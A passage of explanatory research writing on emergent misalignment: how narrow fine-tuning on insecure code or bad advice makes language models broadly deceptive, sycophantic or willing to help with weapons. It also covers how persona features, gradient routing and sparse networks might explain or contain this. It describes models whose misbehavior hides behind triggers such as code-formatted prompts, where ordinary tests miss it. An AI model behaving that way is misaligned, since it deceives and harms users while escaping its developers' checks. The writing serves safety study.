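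How much the misalignment spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out questions from the subject of the training data. If a behavior's rate was $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, they report

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4, because it uses up 40% of the room left. The table shows some of their averages over the datasets.

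| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Fine-tuning on good replies to the same prompts had almost no effect. The figures for deception make the effect of training look larger than it was, because the models already counted as deceptive on 46% to 70% of the questions beforehand. For Gemma-4-31B, 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Still, that model became more deceptive while its other behaviors hardly changed, so training can change one behavior without much effect on the others.

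The two newest models changed least, but this may not be because their behaviors are more separable. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, and their LoRA additions did not modify the mechanism that most layers of Qwen3.8-27B use in place of ordinary attention. Ministral's high score may also partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on general tests fell by almost 7 points.

### One cause for many behaviors

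If a network had a separate mechanism for each kind of bad behavior, training on insecure code should have changed only the one for code. The spread suggests that the behaviors share a cause inside the network, as refusals and warnings did in the model with a single danger variable. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features:

1. Record every feature on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
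2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Steer the original model toward each one, to see whether it becomes misaligned.
4. Steer the fine-tuned models away from it, to see whether they recover.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm or satire.

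On this account, GPT-4o learned during its original training to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. Strengthening its imitation of a villain makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the error on the new examples, but it also makes the villain's other habits more likely.

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activity fell most responds to explanatory writing and to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, without making their answers incoherent. But many of the features that best restored good behavior had only a limited ability to cause bad behavior when suppressed in the original model. Recovery after steering therefore doesn't prove that a change in the steered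 feature caused the misalignment, because the steering may only counteract the cause.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar explanation by a simpler method. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a vector for evil is the difference between the model's mean activations for answers given under an instruction to be evil and those given under an instruction to be helpful. Narrow fine-tuning moves a model along this vector. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls such vectors gateway features because the harmful behaviors must already exist in the weights, and moving along the vector gives access to them.

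Developers can also use the vector to try to prevent the spread. If they add it to the activations during fine-tuning, training pushes the weights less in that direction. When they stop adding it after training, the model is less evil than it would otherwise have been. Kaczér and colleagues found that this worked well for ordinary fine-tuning but made the model worse at learning the narrow behavior, and that it could stop reinforcement learning from working at all. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), persona vectors may also be partly entangled with refusal, although this made models safer in most of the paper's tests.

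These experiments are good evidence that a few directions can control many misaligned behaviors, but weaker evidence that those behaviors have a single natural cause. Steering toward almost any trait changes dozens of others, so it is not surprising that some direction produces many kinds of misbehavior, especially after a search through 1,000 candidates. It is harder to dismiss the finding that one feature separated models trained on so many subjects.

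### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A shared cause explains how the behaviors could change together, but not why training changes it. Gradient descent could have taught the model to write insecure code without changing its other behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that this narrow solution requires a larger change to the weights and is less stable. They suppressed the spread by penalizing departures from the original model's outputs, but it returned after a little more training without the penalty.

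A model with two weights shows why a smaller change can win. Let the score for giving a harmful answer be

$$s = 3g + nd,$$

where $d$ is 1 if the prompt looks like a coding task and 0 otherwise. Increasing $g$ makes the model harmful everywhere, and increasing $n$ makes it harmful only on coding tasks. The factor of 3 stands for machinery that the model already has for imitating villains, so that a small change in $g$ has a large effect.

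Both weights start at 0, and the examples of insecure code require $s = 10$ when $d = 1$. The narrow solution is $g = 0$ and $n = 10$, which moves the weights a distance of 10. Gradient descent changes $g$ three times as fast as $n$ and stops at

$$g = 3, \qquad n = 1,$$

a distance of only about 3.2. The score on coding tasks is $9 + 1 = 10$, as required. The score on everything else is 9, although no example asked for that.

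In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell, to try to make training find a narrower solution. None of the schedules led to clearly better behavior on other subjects at the same or lower training error. This fits the example, in which changing the learning rate changes how fast the weights move but not where they stop. The result doesn't rule out a narrow solution.

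In the example, we can get one by adding ordinary conversations, which require $s = 0$ when $d = 0$. This requirement forces $g$ to 0 and $n$ to 10. The model then behaves well in conversation but is as harmful as before whenever a prompt looks like a coding task.

Dubiński and colleagues found something like this in real models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when they asked for answers as Python strings, 25% were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

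These models still gave harmful answers on many subjects, but only in response to a narrower set of prompts. A developer who tested such a model with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the edit was surgical.

The two-weight model also predicts that, starting from $g = 3$ and $n = 1$, good examples of code push both weights back to 0, while good examples from outside coding push $g$ to 0 but leave $n$ at 1. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they repaired the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. By the end of training, though, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

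*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that a few good examples appeared to undo the damage almost at once, but attributes this largely to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. Without that difference, more training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rates of misalignment, and that this accounts for much of the disagreement over whether mixing in good examples works.

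Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of keeping fine-tuning narrow. One was a penalty on departing from the original model's outputs:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the examples} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the outputs have moved and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They computed it on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so it opposed the intended change along with the unintended ones. It prevented the spread, but it also prevented the narrow misbehavior and made the model worse at learning an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. The best results came from mixing in good examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does. These specify what should stay the same, though Dubiński and colleagues' results are a reason to test such a model on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

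### Alternatives to a single persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalization from the training data. They used activations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. The farther away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The relationship looks somewhat stronger than it is because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. They found no consistent relationship with distance when they instructed a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, which suggests that fine-tuning does not make a model adopt the same evil persona on every prompt.

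Li and colleagues also tested whether different datasets produce the same direction. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. The version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

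That is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove misalignment with one edit. It doesn't rule out a shared cause, though, because a difference of averages also includes any other differences between the two sets of answers. The form of the examples matters too. When Li and colleagues put the same content into both forms, the code examples caused only about half as much misalignment on average as the advice examples.

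Another explanation is forgetting. Models learn from a huge amount of text before developers train them to behave well, and any further training might wear that good behavior away. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. The questions that fine-tuned models answered badly overlapped somewhat with those the model had answered badly before it learned to be an assistant, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. Forgetting also doesn't easily explain the control results, because training on secure code or good advice should wear away good behavior too. And when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o with no safety training to forget, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

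What the model already knows may also affect how much misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial data from five subjects and found that misalignment spread more from subjects the model had learned well. This may be because a wrong answer counts as misbehavior only if the model knows the right one.

Misaligned models differ in more than degree. The evidence therefore fits a handful of shared causes, which different training data strengthen in different proportions, better than a single cause that varies in strength. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that most studies use. In a typical pair, the largest difference in any one behavior was 0.28, four times what chance would produce. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend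 more crimes but did not make it get more facts wrong, whereas steering it toward a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors.

### Sending lessons to chosen weights

If ordinary training mixes behaviors together, a developer could change the training to keep them apart. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights learn from which examples.

To compute a gradient, the software starts at the error and works backward through the network, from each activation to the weights that produced it. Gradient routing multiplies this backward signal by a number at chosen points, usually 1 to let it pass or 0 to block it. The network's output on the example stays the same, but weights behind a block learn nothing from the example by that path. A developer who wanted to be able to remove virology, for instance, would do the following:

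1. Reserve part of the network for virology before training starts.
2. Label the training text that is about virology.
3. On labeled text, block the backward signal everywhere except in the reserved part.
4. On all other text, train as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

Suppose predicting a virology term requires two weights, $a$ in the main part and $b$ in the reserved part, to add up to 1. Ordinary training, starting both weights at 0, gives $a = b = 0.5$, so deleting $b$ removes only half the knowledge. With routing, $a$ stays at 0 and $b$ rises to 1, so deleting $b$ removes all of it.

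In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, the loss after removal and some retraining was 0.182 higher on the text to be forgotten and 0.032 higher on general text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so the typical probability fell by about 17% on the text to be forgotten and 3% on general text. The 17% figure may understate how much specialist knowledge the model lost, because most words in a specialist text are ordinary. Even so, the separation is partial, and general ability fell slightly.

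Part of the difficulty is that routing keeps virology out of the main part of the network but still lets ordinary knowledge into the reserved part, which is later deleted. Suppose a rule of grammar also needs two such weights, one in each part, to add up to 1. Ordinary text trains both parts, so each weight ends up at 0.5, and deleting the reserved one leaves the rule with half the total it needs.

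*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) addresses this with selective gradient masking. On ordinary text, the method sometimes runs the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the main part learns to work without them. In the example, the main weight for grammar can then rise to 1, so deleting the reserved weights does not harm grammar.

Selective gradient masking also computes every gradient normally and then discards the updates to the main weights, whereas gradient routing blocks the training signal at activations. Blocking at activations changes the gradients of other weights whose signal would have passed through them. It can also let some knowledge of virology into weights that are meant to stay free of it, because the second matrix in a feed-forward layer learns from the signal at the layer's output, before that signal reaches the blocked neurons.

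Both methods require the developer to decide before training what to isolate. Once the developer deletes the part set aside for a subject, the finished model can no longer use it. Editing a finished network has neither drawback, but unlearning methods applied after training often suppress particular wordings more than the knowledge behind them. Routing is meant to keep that knowledge out of the main weights during training.

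Labels limit what routing can do. If a textbook explains how cells work and how viruses enter them, someone must decide which passages count as virology. If a fact that belongs to both subjects is stored in the reserved part of the network, removing virology also damages cell biology, but if it is stored in the main part, some virology remains.

### Networks with fewer connections

Weight-sparse transformers separate computations without anyone choosing a subject in advance. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each neuron can use only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) measured the effect by removing as much of a network as possible while it could still do a simple task. The part that remained was the circuit for that task. At a similar overall loss, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense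 networks, which keep all their weights. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

Small circuits make it much easier to find what to edit, but circuit size doesn't measure isolation. Two small circuits can share a node, and ablating that node would damage performance on both tasks. A test of isolation would have to ablate one circuit and measure performance on the other tasks, as researchers did with language and reasoning neurons.

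*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights. In an ordinary, dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. In the sparse networks, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's two tests, a far larger share than in dense networks.

Sparsity reduces a network's capability at a given size, because a dense network can copy any sparse one by setting the same weights to zero, and forcing those zeros only removes options. The comparison at equal loss leaves out this reduction, since it matches networks by how well they predict text rather than by how much compute they take to train. Instead of replacing a dense model, developers can train a sparse one alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. The OpenAI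 paper trained the pair so that a computation could switch between the two networks from layer to layer and still predict text well. An editor might then find a mechanism in the sparse network, edit it there, and transfer the edit to the dense one, if the bridge keeps other features separate.

An older approach rewards clustering directly. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) added this reward to the training loss, and also tried starting from weights that were already clustered. Both methods made small image classifiers more clustered with little loss of accuracy. But a better clustering score does not guarantee that an editor can change one behavior alone, as the example of two clusters joined by a single link showed.

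### What sharing saves and separation costs

The two-weight model suggests why training spreads some behaviors and how routing could prevent that spread. Gradient descent used the general weight because it was three times as effective as the narrow one. If a developer blocked all updates to $g$, training on insecure code would have to raise $n$ to 10, moving the weights about three times as far, but the score outside coding would stay at 0. If the general weight had been only a third as effective as the narrow one, training would have produced $n = 9$ and $g = 3$, and the score outside coding would have been 1.

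Separate experiments support each main part of this picture. Soligo and colleagues measured the difference in distance between general and narrow solutions in real models, and gradient routing changed where a 0.7-billion-parameter model stored what it learned. Yu and colleagues' replacement layers made steering toward corrigibility much safer, which also suggests that training can separate behaviors that ordinary training left entangled. The general rule that networks share causes whenever sharing is easy remains a conjecture. It fits these results, but the small networks that learned to add two pairs of numbers developed two adders when one would have been enough. Sharing may have been hard there because the numbers arrived at different input neurons, or training may not find every opportunity to share.

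The idea that routing could isolate a disposition such as malice is more speculative. Text about virology is fairly easy to label, but a model can learn about malice from novels, news and history, and it needs some of that knowledge to recognize a scam or write a convincing villain. Labeling is harder still because the effect of an example can depend on the request. The same insecure code caused broad misalignment after one kind of request but not after the educational requests used as a control.
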